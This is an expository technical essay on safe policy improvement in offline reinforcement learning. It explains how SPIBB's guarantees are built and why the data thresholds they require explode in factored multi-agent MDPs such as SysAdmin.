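# Why exact safe policy improvement guarantees break down in factored multi-agent MDPs with large state and action spaces

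## The promise of safe policy improvement and the setting with many agents

Safe policy improvement (SPI) is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing sequences of actions. An operator runs a system under existing decision rules and has a log of what happened. Without testing anything on the real system, an SPI algorithm uses the rules and the log to compute new rules that, with high probability, perform no worse than the old ones, up to a stated margin. Researchers have proved such guarantees for problems small enough to write down as a table of situations and actions. With many agents acting together, the table grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the guarantees become useless or impossible to compute at surprisingly small team sizes.

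Such guarantees are needed in settings where a bad update stays in force for a long time. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, mention software that runs on many devices and cannot be patched quickly, as well as crop management and clinical tests, where the outcome of a treatment shows only after several years. Simão (2023) also points out, in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, that the people responsible for a running system are hard to persuade to switch if the new policy might do considerably worse than the current one.

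### Policies, data and the estimated model

The standard mathematical description of such a system is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so earlier history adds nothing. A policy π gives, for each state, a probability for each action. Its performance ρ(π, M) in an MDP M is the expected discounted return from the initial state:

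$$\rho(\pi, M) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return.

Most reinforcement learning agents learn by acting and seeing what happens. In offline (or batch) reinforcement learning the agent has only a fixed dataset of transitions, each of which records a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The policy that produced the dataset is the baseline policy, π0, which many papers call the behaviour policy. From the dataset one can build an estimated model, an MDP whose transition probabilities are simply the observed frequencies:

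$$\hat T(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{N_D(s, a, s')}{N_D(s, a)}$$

Here N_D(s, a) counts how often action a occurs in state s in the dataset D, and N_D(s, a, s′) counts how often s′ follows. If the baseline restarted a faulty machine four times and the machine recovered three times, the estimated chance of recovery is 0.75. If the baseline restarted it once and it recovered, the estimate is 1. The estimated model does not distinguish this 1 from a 1 based on ten thousand trials, and a planner that maximises return in that model will tend to favour actions that look good only because a few samples happened to turn out well.

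Changing the learning algorithm does not help much. Simão recounts a result from Laroche's group showing that, on problems with finitely many states, the classical offline algorithms all converge to the same policy. That policy is optimal for the estimated model but can perform terribly in the real environment.

### The criterion

SPI adds a condition that ties the new policy to the old one. Write M* for the true MDP, which nobody knows, and π_I for the new policy. The SPI criterion is

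$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi_I, M^*) \ge \rho(\pi_0, M^*) - \zeta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return in the real system is at most ζ below the baseline's. Suppose the baseline earns 12, ζ = 1 and δ = 0.05. A new policy that earns 11.2 then satisfies the inequality, and the algorithm may produce a policy that earns less than 11 in at most one case out of twenty.

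So the word "improvement" slightly overstates the guarantee. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, state that ζ is a slack parameter and that improvement need not happen. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) calls ζ the admissible performance loss. The operator also cannot always choose ζ freely. Usually, the operator fixes δ and a minimum number of observations, then accepts whatever ζ results from the calculation.

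The probability in the guarantee is over the random draw of the dataset. The true system is fixed, and so is the new policy once the algorithm has returned it. But running the same baseline again for the same length of time would have produced a different log, and the algorithm would have computed a different policy from it. The parameter δ caps the probability of getting a log that leads to a policy worse than the baseline by more than the allowed slack. An operator with only one log cannot tell whether it is one of these misleading logs.

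The experiments by Laroche and colleagues follow this reading. They generated a random dataset, trained a policy on it and measured the policy's performance, and repeated this 100,000 times. Their formal bounds, which they describe as Bayesian, instead hold the log fixed and place the probability on the MDPs that could have produced it. The two probabilities can have different values. Below, δ refers to the probability over datasets, which is what repeated experiments test.

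### What this kind of safety leaves out

"Safe" here means that the new policy is unlikely to have a lower expected return than the baseline. Laroche and colleagues call safety an overloaded term in reinforcement learning. Their list of its other meanings includes whether a person can interrupt the agent and whether the agent can explore a hazardous environment without harm, neither of which the SPI criterion covers.

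Safe policy improvement (SPI) also has no notion of a dangerous state. If a baseline drives a robot off a ledge once in a thousand runs, a new policy that does so twice in a thousand can still pass by collecting enough extra reward in the other runs. Galesloot and colleagues note that SPI puts no lower bound on actual safety and assumes that the baseline is safe. They add a separate shield, which removes any action from which the worst-case chance of reaching a target state without first entering an unsafe one is too low. Building the shield requires knowing which states are unsafe, which are targets, and which transitions are possible, whereas plain SPI does not require this knowledge.

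Simão separates uncertainty due to the environment's randomness from uncertainty due to the agent's ignorance of how the environment works. SPI addresses the latter. Its criterion uses expected return, which guarantees nothing about the worst trajectories, so a policy with a good average return can satisfy it even if rare runs are disastrous.

SPI has a further gap when there are several agents, because it compares only the team's total return. Suppose two warehouse robots each earn 10 under the baseline, and under a new policy one earns 18 and the other 4. The total rises from 20 to 22, so SPI counts the new policy as an improvement even though the second robot's owner is worse off.

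A guarantee for each agent would need a separate criterion for each. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) has a similar guarantee for games. A player's new policy may depart from that player's own baseline only in situations the data cover, and it does no worse than that baseline, up to estimation error, against the opponents' current strategies. This guarantee applies to one player while the others' strategies stay fixed, whereas the team version lets all agents change at once and covers only their total return.

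### Many agents under one controller

In a multi-agent MDP, n agents cooperate on a common goal. Each agent has its own local actions, and a joint action consists of one local action per agent. If the whole state is visible, a central controller can choose the joint action, which makes the system an ordinary MDP. *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and Parr, 2001) takes this view, treating the system as one large MDP whose actions are the joint actions of all the agents. The SPI criterion then applies unchanged, with a joint policy in place of π0. The difficulty comes from the sizes of the state and joint action spaces.

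Large systems usually have structure, however, and one can write it into the model. In a factored multi-agent MDP the state is a list of K variables, or factors, S1 to SK, and each has its own transition rule. Bianchi, Zorzi and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Factored Multi-Agent MDPs*, write the transition function as a product:

$$T(\bar s' \mid \bar s, \bar a) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P_k\big(\bar s'[S_k] \mid D_k(\bar s, \bar a)\big)$$

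The bars mark joint states and joint actions, and s̄′[S_k] is the next value of factor k. The function D_k gives the same label to all state-action pairs that agree on the part of the state and joint action relevant to factor k. Each label stands for one component, which is a local context with its own distribution over the factor's next value.

Bianchi and colleagues illustrate D_k with two machines, each of which an agent can turn on or off, where a machine's next status depends only on its own command. If two joint actions taken in the same state differ only in the command to the second machine, they have the same effect on the first, so D_1 gives both the same label.

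The product form rests on two assumptions. The first is that each factor depends on only a few other variables. Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2003) argue that this is typical of large systems, such as a factory with many production cells. A cell early in the line that produces faulty parts will eventually affect the rest of the factory, but within a single step the interactions are local. The second assumption is that, given the current state and the joint action, the factors' next values are independent of each other. A power cut that knocks out two machines in the same step violates this, unless the current state includes the state of the power supply.

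Factoring makes the description of the transition model compact, but it does not reduce the number of joint states or joint actions. A policy must still specify what to do in every joint state.

### The running example: SysAdmin

Multi-agent SysAdmin, a standard test problem for such models, has a network of n machines with one agent per machine. Each machine has a status (good, faulty or dead) and a load (idle, loaded or success), which makes nine possible conditions. Every machine starts good and idle. At each step, an agent either activates its machine or does nothing, and it earns a reward when the machine reaches good status and a load of success. Bianchi and colleagues connect the machines in a ring, where each has two neighbours, or in a star, where one central machine links to all the others.

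The network matters because a faulty or dead machine makes its neighbours more likely to fail. JuliaPOMDP's documentation describes one software version of the problem, in which each machine has a base probability of failing. Faulty neighbours add a fixed penalty to that probability, scaled by the fraction of neighbours that are faulty, and dead neighbours add a second penalty in the same way. If one of two neighbours is faulty and the other is dead, half of each penalty is added. A machine earns its reward only if it starts the step with a job loaded, receives the action numbered 0, and ends the step with the job done. The best action for a machine therefore depends on the condition of its neighbours, which gives the agents a reason to coordinate.

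If there are n machines, each with nine conditions and two local actions, there are 9^n joint states and 2^n joint actions, so each extra machine multiplies the number of state-action pairs by 18.

| Machines (n) | Joint states (9^n) | Joint actions (2^n) | State-action pairs (18^n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 729 | 8 | 5,832 |
| 8 | 43,046,721 | 256 | about 1.1 × 10^10 |
| 32 | about 3.4 × 10^30 | about 4.3 × 10^9 | about 1.5 × 10^40 |

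Each row corresponds to a size in the experiments of Bianchi and colleagues. Three machines was the most that SPI methods built on full tables could handle in their tests, eight was the size of their main safety test, and 32 was their largest network. Earlier SPI papers used MDPs with 25 states and fewer than 10 actions, which are smaller than the one in the top row.

### Three things that "exact" can mean

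People call an SPI guarantee exact for three different reasons, and a method can keep one of these properties while it loses another.

The bound can be exact, meaning that it holds for the operator's finite dataset with a computable ζ, not only as the amount of data goes to infinity. Laroche and colleagues prove a finite-data bound for SPIBB, their algorithm that copies the baseline wherever there are too few observations.

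The optimisation can be exact. An SPI method typically searches a restricted set of allowed policies for the one with the highest return in the estimated model, and exact optimisation means that it finds the true maximum over that set. Laroche and colleagues prove this for SPIBB in a separate theorem, and there is a good reason to keep the two theorems apart. They also tried a relaxed variant, which may lower the probability of a rarely observed action but may not raise it. The proof of convergence to the best allowed policy still applies to the variant. The proof of the safety bound does not. (In their experiments the variant was, if anything, safer than the original, which says something about how loose such bounds are.)

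Losing exact optimisation is the less serious loss. The error bound holds for every policy in the allowed set at once, so it still covers a suboptimal policy if the search stops at one within that set. The operator mostly gives up some improvement, provided the policy performs at least as well as the baseline in the estimated model.

Last, the execution can be exact, meaning that the policy that runs on the system is the same one the theorem covers. This is easy to ensure for a small table, since the algorithm computes the policy once and stores it. For large problems, the algorithm of Bianchi and colleagues stores no policy and instead picks each joint action when it is needed, by simulating possible futures from the current state. Their safety theorem applies in the limit where the number of simulations tends to infinity, the routine for combining the agents' choices converges, and the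 rule for exploring during simulation splits cleanly across agents. They describe the last condition as an open problem. In their SysAdmin scaling tests, the algorithm ran 100 simulations, so it executed an approximation to the policy in the theorem, and the theorem does not bound the approximation error.

### False, vacuous and trivially met guarantees

A guarantee can also fall short for reasons that have little to do with exactness, and it helps to treat these separately because their remedies differ.

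A guarantee is false if the new policy is worse than the baseline by more than the slack more often than δ allows. This can happen even when the proof is correct, because the proof may assume something untrue of the system. For example, it may assume that factors change independently when a shared power supply can take several down together. In a simulator, one can look for false guarantees by running the method many times and counting how often the new policy falls short. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) reports a mistake rate, the probability of returning a policy worse than the baseline, and its method kept the corresponding error at or below 0.05 across more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data. A real system with only one log cannot be checked this way.

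A vacuous guarantee is true but rules out nothing. In the earlier example, the baseline earns 12. If rewards are never negative, no policy can earn less than 0, so a bound with ζ = 12 or more holds for every policy, including the worst. Vacuous bounds also arise in practice. Laroche and colleagues discuss an older bound that depends on the largest error anywhere in the estimated transition probabilities. This error is the sum of absolute differences between the estimated and true distributions, and it reaches its maximum of 2 when the two do not overlap at all. In all of their experiments, the largest error would have been 2. A single state-action pair missing from the dataset is enough to cause this, however good the data are elsewhere.

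An algorithm can also meet the guarantee by outputting the baseline policy. The return is then identical to the baseline's, so the criterion holds with ζ = 0 for every dataset. Simão notes that an algorithm that always does this counts as safe under the definition. Its mistake rate is zero, so identifying such an algorithm requires measuring how often it outputs a strictly better policy. *Policy Learning with Abstention* reports this separately as the improvement rate.

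Methods that fall back on the baseline when data are scarce usually fail by returning it without improvement. Bianchi and colleagues present this as a strength of their algorithm, whose search converges to the baseline where the estimated model is poor. This behavior is sensible, but it means that good safety results on small datasets are weak evidence by themselves. When the algorithm returns the baseline unchanged, the true loss is exactly zero, yet the theorem's formula can still give a ζ larger than the whole range of possible returns.

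## How the tabular guarantee is built

The SPI criterion gives a test for a new policy but no way of finding one. Laroche and colleagues start from an older formulation by Delage and Mannor, the percentile criterion, which adds a goal to the test. It uses the Bayesian reading of the probability, with a distribution P(M | D) over the possible MDPs given the dataset D. The goal is the policy with the highest average return over that distribution, among the policies that pass the test:

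$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(\cdot\mid D)}\big[\rho(\pi, M)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{M \sim P(\cdot \mid D)}\big(\rho(\pi, M) \ge \rho(\pi_0, M) - \zeta\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

Suppose three MDPs are consistent with the data, with probabilities 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. A candidate policy beats the baseline by 3 in the first, but falls short of it by 1 in the second and by 8 in the third. With ζ = 1 and δ = 0.05 the candidate passes, because the only loss greater than ζ has probability 0.04, which is below δ. With δ = 0.03 it fails.

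Real problems leave infinitely many MDPs possible, and Laroche and colleagues describe the average over them as intractable. The usual way round this is to replace the distribution with a set, written Ξ, of all MDPs whose transition probabilities lie close to the observed frequencies:

$$\sum_{s'} \big|T(s' \mid s,a) - \hat T(s' \mid s,a)\big| \le e(s,a) \quad \text{for every } (s,a)$$

The allowance e(s, a) shrinks as the pair's count grows. If the allowances are large enough, Ξ contains the true MDP with probability at least 1 − δ, so any guarantee that holds for every MDP in Ξ also holds for the true MDP with at least that probability.

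### Robust baseline regret

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, use this set to look for the policy with the largest guaranteed margin over the baseline:

$$\pi_S \in \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{M \in \Xi}\ \big(\rho(\pi, M) - \rho(\pi_0, M)\big)$$

The baseline is a candidate, and its margin over itself is 0 in every MDP. So the maximum is never negative, and whenever Ξ contains the true MDP, the resulting policy is at least as good as the baseline, without any slack.

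The formula compares both policies' returns in the same MDP, which makes the method less cautious than comparing the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case. Petrik and colleagues give an example with one well-understood state, where the baseline makes a mistake, and one very uncertain state. The policy that corrects the mistake has a return of 11 or −9, depending on how the uncertain state behaves, while the baseline has a return of 10 or −10. The corrected policy is better by 1 either way, but a test that compares its worst case of −9 with the baseline's best case of 10 rejects it.

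The best policy under this criterion may have to randomise. In another of their examples, one action gains 1 over the baseline under the first of two possible transition models and nothing under the second, and another action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees any gain, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an expected gain of 1/2.

Finding π_S is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Petrik and colleagues prove this by a reduction from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Even computing the inner minimum, which means finding the worst MDP for a fixed π, is NP-hard.

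The worst MDP for a single policy is easy to find by shifting as much probability as Ξ allows towards the lowest-value successors at each state and action. This does not work for the difference between two policies' returns, because the policies share transition probabilities wherever they take the same action, and a shift that lowers the new policy's return may lower the baseline's return even more.

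The problem becomes tractable if the operator knows exactly how the system responds to the baseline's own actions, because the baseline's return is then the same throughout Ξ. Petrik and colleagues use this in an approximate algorithm that simply sets the error for those actions to zero. In their grid experiment, averaged over 40 runs, it improved on the baseline even with few samples. Laroche and colleagues object that many baselines are stochastic and give every action some probability, so the algorithm sets the error to zero everywhere and treats the estimated model as exact. They add that the algorithm needs a safety test to keep its guarantee, and that this test consistently failed in their experiments.

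### Requiring enough data everywhere

A computationally easier option is to solve the estimated model as it stands and rely on having enough data. Laroche and colleagues derive the required count from a theorem by Petrik and colleagues. Write V_max for a known upper bound on the absolute value of the return, and |S| and |A| for the numbers of states and actions. The condition is

$$N_D(s,a) \ \ge\ \frac{8V_{max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta} \quad \text{for every } (s,a)$$

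If it holds, then with probability 1 − δ the optimal policy of the estimated model performs within ζ of the best policy in the true MDP. SPI requires much less, only that the new policy perform at most ζ worse than the baseline.

The condition is impractical because it must hold for every state-action pair, as *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (2023) also notes. The baseline policy collected the data, and it may not take all actions equally often. If it takes an action once in every thousand visits to a state, reaching the required count for that action takes a thousand times as many visits to the state. If the baseline is deterministic, it takes only one action in each state, so the others never appear in the data.

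### SPIBB step by step

SPIBB drops the requirement on every pair and instead restricts what the new policy may change. The algorithm has five steps.

1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the dataset, and build the estimated model.
2. Mark every pair with a count below the threshold N∧ as bootstrapped.
3. Starting from the baseline, compute Q(s, a) for each pair, the expected return in the estimated model from taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards.
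4. In each state, give every bootstrapped action exactly its baseline probability. Add up the baseline's probabilities for the remaining actions and give the whole sum to the one with the highest Q.
5. Recompute Q for the new policy and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

Repetition is necessary because a better choice in one state raises the value of the actions that lead there, which can change the best choice in earlier states. The procedure is ordinary policy iteration with a constraint, and Laroche and colleagues report that the constraint adds negligible computation on a full table.

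They illustrate step 4 with a state that has four actions. The table below adds hypothetical counts to their example, with 80 visits to the state, divided exactly in the baseline's proportions, and a threshold of 20.

| Action | Baseline probability | Count | Bootstrapped? | Q in the estimated model | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.1 | 8 | yes | 1 | 0.1 |
| a₂ | 0.4 | 32 | no | 2 | 0 |
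| a₃ | 0.3 | 24 | no | 3 | 0.7 |
| a₄ | 0.2 | 16 | yes | 4 | 0.2 |

Actions a₂ and a₃ have enough data, so their combined probability of 0.7 goes to a₃, the better of the two. Action a₄ looks best but has only 16 observations, so it keeps its 0.2. Action a₁ looks worst, but it also has too little data and keeps its 0.1. The average Q in this state rises from 2.6 to 3.0. An unconstrained planner would always choose a₄ and expect 4.0, based on only 16 observations. The relaxed variant that Laroche and colleagues also tried would move a₁'s 0.1 to a₃. The later *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the fixed rule with a limit on the total change, weighted by uncertainty.

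Because of step 4, the policy at a state can change only if at least two of its actions reach the threshold. If only one does, that action keeps the probability it already had. A deterministic baseline takes only one action in each state, so if it collected the data, SPIBB returns it unchanged, however long the log is.

SPIBB also gives up some improvement. Some policies outside the constrained policy set Π0 may well be safe throughout Ξ and better than any policy inside it. Laroche and colleagues accept this loss because they can prove that every policy in Π0 is safe and can search the set quickly.

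### From counts to returns

The proof of the guarantee begins with a single well-observed pair. Take N independent observations of what follows action a in state s, and compare the observed frequencies with the true probabilities. An inequality by Weissman and colleagues limits the chance that they differ by ε or more in total:

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{s'}\big|T(s'\mid s,a) - \hat T(s'\mid s,a)\big| \ge \varepsilon\Big) \ \le\ 2^{|S|}\, e^{-N\varepsilon^2/2}$$

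The factor 2^|S| counts the subsets of the state space. The total difference between two distributions is twice the largest difference between their probabilities for any one subset of outcomes, so the inequality has to allow for a bad estimate on each subset. The exponential term shrinks fast enough to offset this factor as the number of observations grows. With 25 states and ε = 0.2, the right-hand side is about 0.07 for 1,000 observations and about 10⁻¹⁰ for 2,000.

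The guarantee needs all well-observed pairs to be accurate at the same time. The union bound handles this: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their individual chances. There are at most |S||A| pairs, so it is enough to hold the failure probability of each to δ divided by that number. Solving for ε gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}}$$

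The first 2 inside the logarithm accounts for errors in the rewards, which Laroche and colleagues estimate from the data and Petrik and colleagues assume are known. The logarithm belongs inside the square root, as in the appendix proof by Laroche and colleagues. Any copy of the theorem that shows it outside has a misprint, which would make the required threshold about 26 times larger for a 25-state problem. A smaller difficulty is that the inequality assumes a fixed number of independent samples for each state-action pair, whereas the counts in a log of trajectories are random. The proof by Petrik and colleagues simply assumes that this number is fixed.

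Next, the error in the transitions has to become an error in the return. For one policy in two MDPs, with values V₁ and V₂, expected rewards r₁ and r₂, and transition matrices T₁ and T₂, Petrik and colleagues use the identity

$$V_1 - V_2 = (I - \gamma T_1)^{-1}\big[\,r_1 - r_2 + \gamma\,(T_1 - T_2)V_2\,\big]$$

The bracket contains the error from a single step. If the transition probabilities are off by ε in total and no state is worth more than V_max, the transition part and the reward part are each at most εV_max. The inverse matrix adds up these one-step errors over the whole future, with a total weight of 1/(1 − γ). So the policy's returns in the two MDPs differ by at most 2εV_max/(1 − γ). Laroche and colleagues suspect that the factor 2 is unnecessary, but they have not proved it.

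The estimates for the bootstrapped pairs may still be completely wrong, so the proof avoids relying on them by regrouping the steps of a trajectory. Each well-observed action, together with any bootstrapped actions that follow it, becomes one long jump, which ends when the policy next chooses a well-observed action. All policies in Π0 behave like the baseline during the bootstrapped part, so they share the same jumps and differ only in which jump they start. Each well-observed pair starts at least N∧ jumps in the data, and the proof applies the inequality to these jumps.

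The regrouping explains two conditions of the theorem. First, the baseline must have collected the data, because otherwise the jumps in the log would not follow the baseline. A footnote to the proof states this condition. Second, the policy must copy the baseline's probabilities exactly. The relaxed variant changes what happens mid-jump, so the proof no longer covers it.

The same argument shows why a search that stops early keeps its error bound. Laroche and colleagues state their lemma for the optimal policy, but the proof contains the inequality

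$$\big|\rho(\pi, M^*) - \rho(\pi, \hat M)\big| \ \le\ \frac{2\varepsilon V_{max}}{1-\gamma} \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi_0$$

where M̂ is the estimated model. The event behind it, that all jumps have accurate estimates, does not depend on which policy the algorithm later picks.

### The two terms of the slack

The baseline belongs to Π0, so the inequality applies to it as well as to the new policy π_I. In the worst case, the estimated model overrates the new policy by the full amount and underrates the baseline by the full amount. Adding the two errors gives the slack in the SPIBB theorem:

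$$\zeta = \frac{4\varepsilon V_{max}}{1-\gamma} - \big(\rho(\pi_I, \hat M) - \rho(\pi_0, \hat M)\big)$$

The first term accounts for the error from estimating the model from finite data. The second is the gain over the baseline in the estimated model, which the operator can calculate once the algorithm has finished. If the first term is 0.3 and the gain is 0.5, then ζ = 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the theorem guarantees that the new policy earns at least 0.2 more than the baseline. The gain is never negative for the optimal policy in Π0, but it can be for other policies in Π0, and a negative gain increases the slack.

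*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) describes a trade-off in choosing the threshold N∧. Raising it reduces the error term, but also reduces the possible gain because the policy may change fewer state-action pairs. If N∧ is so high that every pair is bootstrapped, the policy is identical to the baseline and performs the same.

Adding the two errors separately also makes the bound looser than necessary. Petrik and colleagues criticised comparing a pessimistic estimate of the new policy with an optimistic estimate of the baseline, and SPIBB's error term does much the same thing. The two policies run in the same MDP and usually agree in most states, so a large part of their errors should cancel. The formula does not include this cancellation, so it can give a large ζ even when the algorithm returns the baseline unchanged.

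### The threshold that the theorem needs

The operator does not know the gain in advance. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, therefore set it to zero and solve for the threshold:

$$N_\wedge = \frac{32V_{max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}$$

For a gridworld with 25 states and 4 actions, with γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and an allowed loss of a tenth of the maximum return (ζ = 0.1 V_max), the fraction is 32/(0.1² × 0.05²) = 1,280,000 and the logarithm is about 25.6. The threshold is therefore about 33 million observations of each state-action pair that the algorithm is to treat as reliable. Changing the policy in a single state requires at least two such pairs, and so at least 66 million visits to that state.

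Most of this number comes from the fraction. Going from 95% to 99.95% confidence adds only 4.6 to the logarithm and raises the threshold by 18%, while halving ζ quadruples it. With γ = 0.95, the error term is 80 ε V_max, so a slack of 0.1 V_max requires each estimated distribution to have a total error of at most 0.00125.

The 2^|S| term also raises the threshold less than it appears to, at least in a problem this small. It treats every state as a possible successor, but a move in the gridworld used by Laroche and colleagues has only four possible outcomes. If this were known in advance, 2⁴ could replace 2²⁵, and the threshold would fall from 33 million to about 14 million. If Laroche and colleagues are right that their factor 2 is unnecessary, removing it would lower the original 33 million to about 8 million. Wienhöft and colleagues prove tighter bounds by splitting transitions into two-way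 choices, but for a 100-state example they still need over 10 million samples per state-action pair, which they call infeasible.

Researchers use much lower thresholds in experiments. Laroche and colleagues show gridworld results for values between 5 and 100. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, searched for the best-performing values and chose 10 for randomly generated MDPs and 7 for Wet Chicken, a 25-state problem about steering a boat near a waterfall. The next table shows the error term at various thresholds in the 25-state gridworld, with the same γ and δ as before.

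| Threshold N∧ | Transition error ε | Error term in ζ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.20 | 256 V_max |
| 20 | 1.60 | 128 V_max |
| 100 | 0.72 | 57 V_max |
| 2.05 million | 0.005 | 0.4 V_max |
| 33 million | 0.00125 | 0.1 V_max |

At N∧ = 5, the bound on the transition error is above the maximum possible error of 2, so the first step of the proof is vacuous. At 20 and 100, the transition bound is below 2, but multiplying it by 80 V_max gives a vacuous bound on the loss. Returns in this gridworld lie between 0 and 1, so V_max is 1. The baseline earns 0.4, so a policy cannot lose more than 0.4 against it. Leaving the gain aside, the theorem rules out some of these possible losses only above roughly 2 million observations per pair. Including the gain would not make the bound informative at 5, 20 or 100, because the gain cannot exceed 1.

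Scholl and colleagues tested provably safe algorithms and similarly found that the bounds become useful in practice only with huge amounts of data.

### What happened in the gridworld

SPIBB nevertheless did well with these low thresholds. The gridworld of Laroche and colleagues is 5 × 5, and the agent starts at the bottom left and earns 1 for reaching the top right. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.75, to each side with probability 0.10, and backwards with probability 0.05. The baseline has a return of 0.4, and the optimal policy has a return of 0.6.

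Laroche and colleagues ran every algorithm 100,000 times at each dataset size, from 10 to 10,000 trajectories. They reported the mean return and the 1% conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return over the worst 1% of runs, here the worst 1,000. If that average is above the baseline, fewer than 1% of runs fell below the baseline, which amounts to meeting the SPI criterion with ζ = 0 and δ = 0.01.

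SPIBB's 1% CVaR stayed at or above the baseline, except for a slight shortfall with low thresholds on datasets of 10 trajectories. Higher thresholds made SPIBB more conservative, but with N∧ = 20 it still came close to the optimum on large datasets.

Solving the estimated model directly improved on the baseline on average, but the worst runs were catastrophic, at times even with very large datasets. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that even a large dataset may contain only one or two examples of them. Wienhöft and colleagues reran the gridworld with 1,000 repetitions per dataset size, and this method's worst runs again fell significantly below the baseline at several sizes.

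A competing robust method, which maximises the worst-case return, learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where it had the most data, instead of heading for the goal. Another safe method, which subtracts a penalty for rarely observed actions, matched SPIBB's mean return with a penalty weight of 0.003, but its worst runs on small datasets fell below the baseline. At 0.002 the penalty had almost no effect, and at 0.004 it kept the agent from approaching the goal.

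Laroche and colleagues also deliberately broke one of the theorem's conditions by collecting the data with a uniformly random policy instead of the baseline. SPIBB still beat its competitors, but it was no longer completely safe with thresholds up to 10 and datasets of up to 20 trajectories.

The theorem explains little of these results. Laroche and colleagues also tested SPIBB on randomly generated MDPs, including some where the baseline was already very good and hard to improve. For those, they say that losing half the distance between the baseline and the optimum is still a good performance, and that the theory predicts such a loss because it allows a slack of ζ. But with N∧ = 10, as in those tests, ζ is larger than any possible loss, so the theorem would hold even for a policy that never reached the goal.

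The gridworld results support the rule of leaving rarely tried actions alone, which seems to work with far less data than the proof requires. It is hard to know how much less in a new problem. Laroche and colleagues found that 20 was a good threshold by measuring every policy in the true gridworld, and Scholl and colleagues chose their values by a similar search. An operator with one log and no simulator cannot tune the threshold this way. The formula gives a threshold that no log of realistic size will reach, and a threshold taken from someone else's benchmark has no useful bound.

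## Sparse data: most joint actions are never observed

For a 25-state gridworld, the SPIBB theorem requires about 33 million observations of each state-action pair where the policy may change. Adding agents raises this threshold and multiplies the number of pairs among which the logged data is divided. A tighter proof can remove most of the growth in the threshold but can't reduce the number of pairs.

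### Two separate explosions

In SysAdmin with 8 machines, γ = 0.9 and an allowed loss of a tenth of the maximum return, the threshold is about 9.5 × 10¹² visits for each state-action pair. The threshold formula multiplies a fraction by a logarithm. The fraction, 32V_max²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²), is 320,000 regardless of the number of machines. The logarithm contains the factor 2^|S|, which contributes about 29.8 million because there are 9⁸ joint states. Its other factors add about 27.

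There are 18⁸ pairs, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁰. The largest dataset that Bianchi and colleagues used for a ring of machines has 50,000 trajectories. If each has 20 steps, like their test runs, the dataset contains a million transitions. Even if all of them were samples of the same pair, the dataset would need to be about ten million times larger to have enough samples of that pair. If each transition contained a different pair, the dataset would cover about one pair in 11,000, with one sample of each.

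Lowering the threshold by hand, as researchers do in small problems, only partly solves this. With a threshold of 20 observations per pair, a million transitions are enough for at most 50,000 pairs to reach it, or one pair in 220,000.

### Splitting each transition into two-way choices

The formula contains the factor 2^|S| because the proof allows for an estimation error on every subset of possible next states. Wienhöft and colleagues remove this factor by replacing each transition with a chain of steps that each have two possible outcomes.

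Suppose an action leads to states s₁, s₂ and s₃ with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the rewritten MDP, the action leads to s₁ or to an auxiliary state, each with probability 0.5. From the auxiliary state, the process moves to s₂ with probability 0.6 or to s₃ with probability 0.4. The chance of reaching s₂ is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, as before. Auxiliary states have only one action, no reward and no discount, so every policy's return is unchanged.

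The logged data splits in the same way, so one observation of s₃ becomes an observation of "not s₁" followed by one of "s₃ rather than s₂". Wienhöft and colleagues stress that this adds no information. Only the proof uses the larger MDP, so nobody has to build it, and SPIBB runs unchanged.

With two outcomes per choice, 2² replaces 2^|S|. In exchange the number of states rises, to at most |S|²|A|, but that number sits inside the logarithm without an exponent of its own. The threshold becomes

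$$N_\wedge^{2s} = \frac{32V_{max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{8|S|^2|A|^2}{\delta}$$

In SysAdmin, |S||A| = 18ⁿ, so the logarithm equals log(8/δ) + 2n log 18. Each extra machine adds about 5.8 to the logarithm and about 1.85 million observations to the threshold. The threshold now grows linearly with the number of agents instead of exponentially. The next table uses δ = 0.05.

| Machines | State-action pairs | SPIBB threshold | Two-successor threshold |
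|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,832 | 1.7 × 10⁸ | 7.2 million |
| 8 | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 9.5 × 10¹² | 16 million |
| 32 | 1.5 × 10⁴⁰ | 7.6 × 10³⁵ | 61 million |

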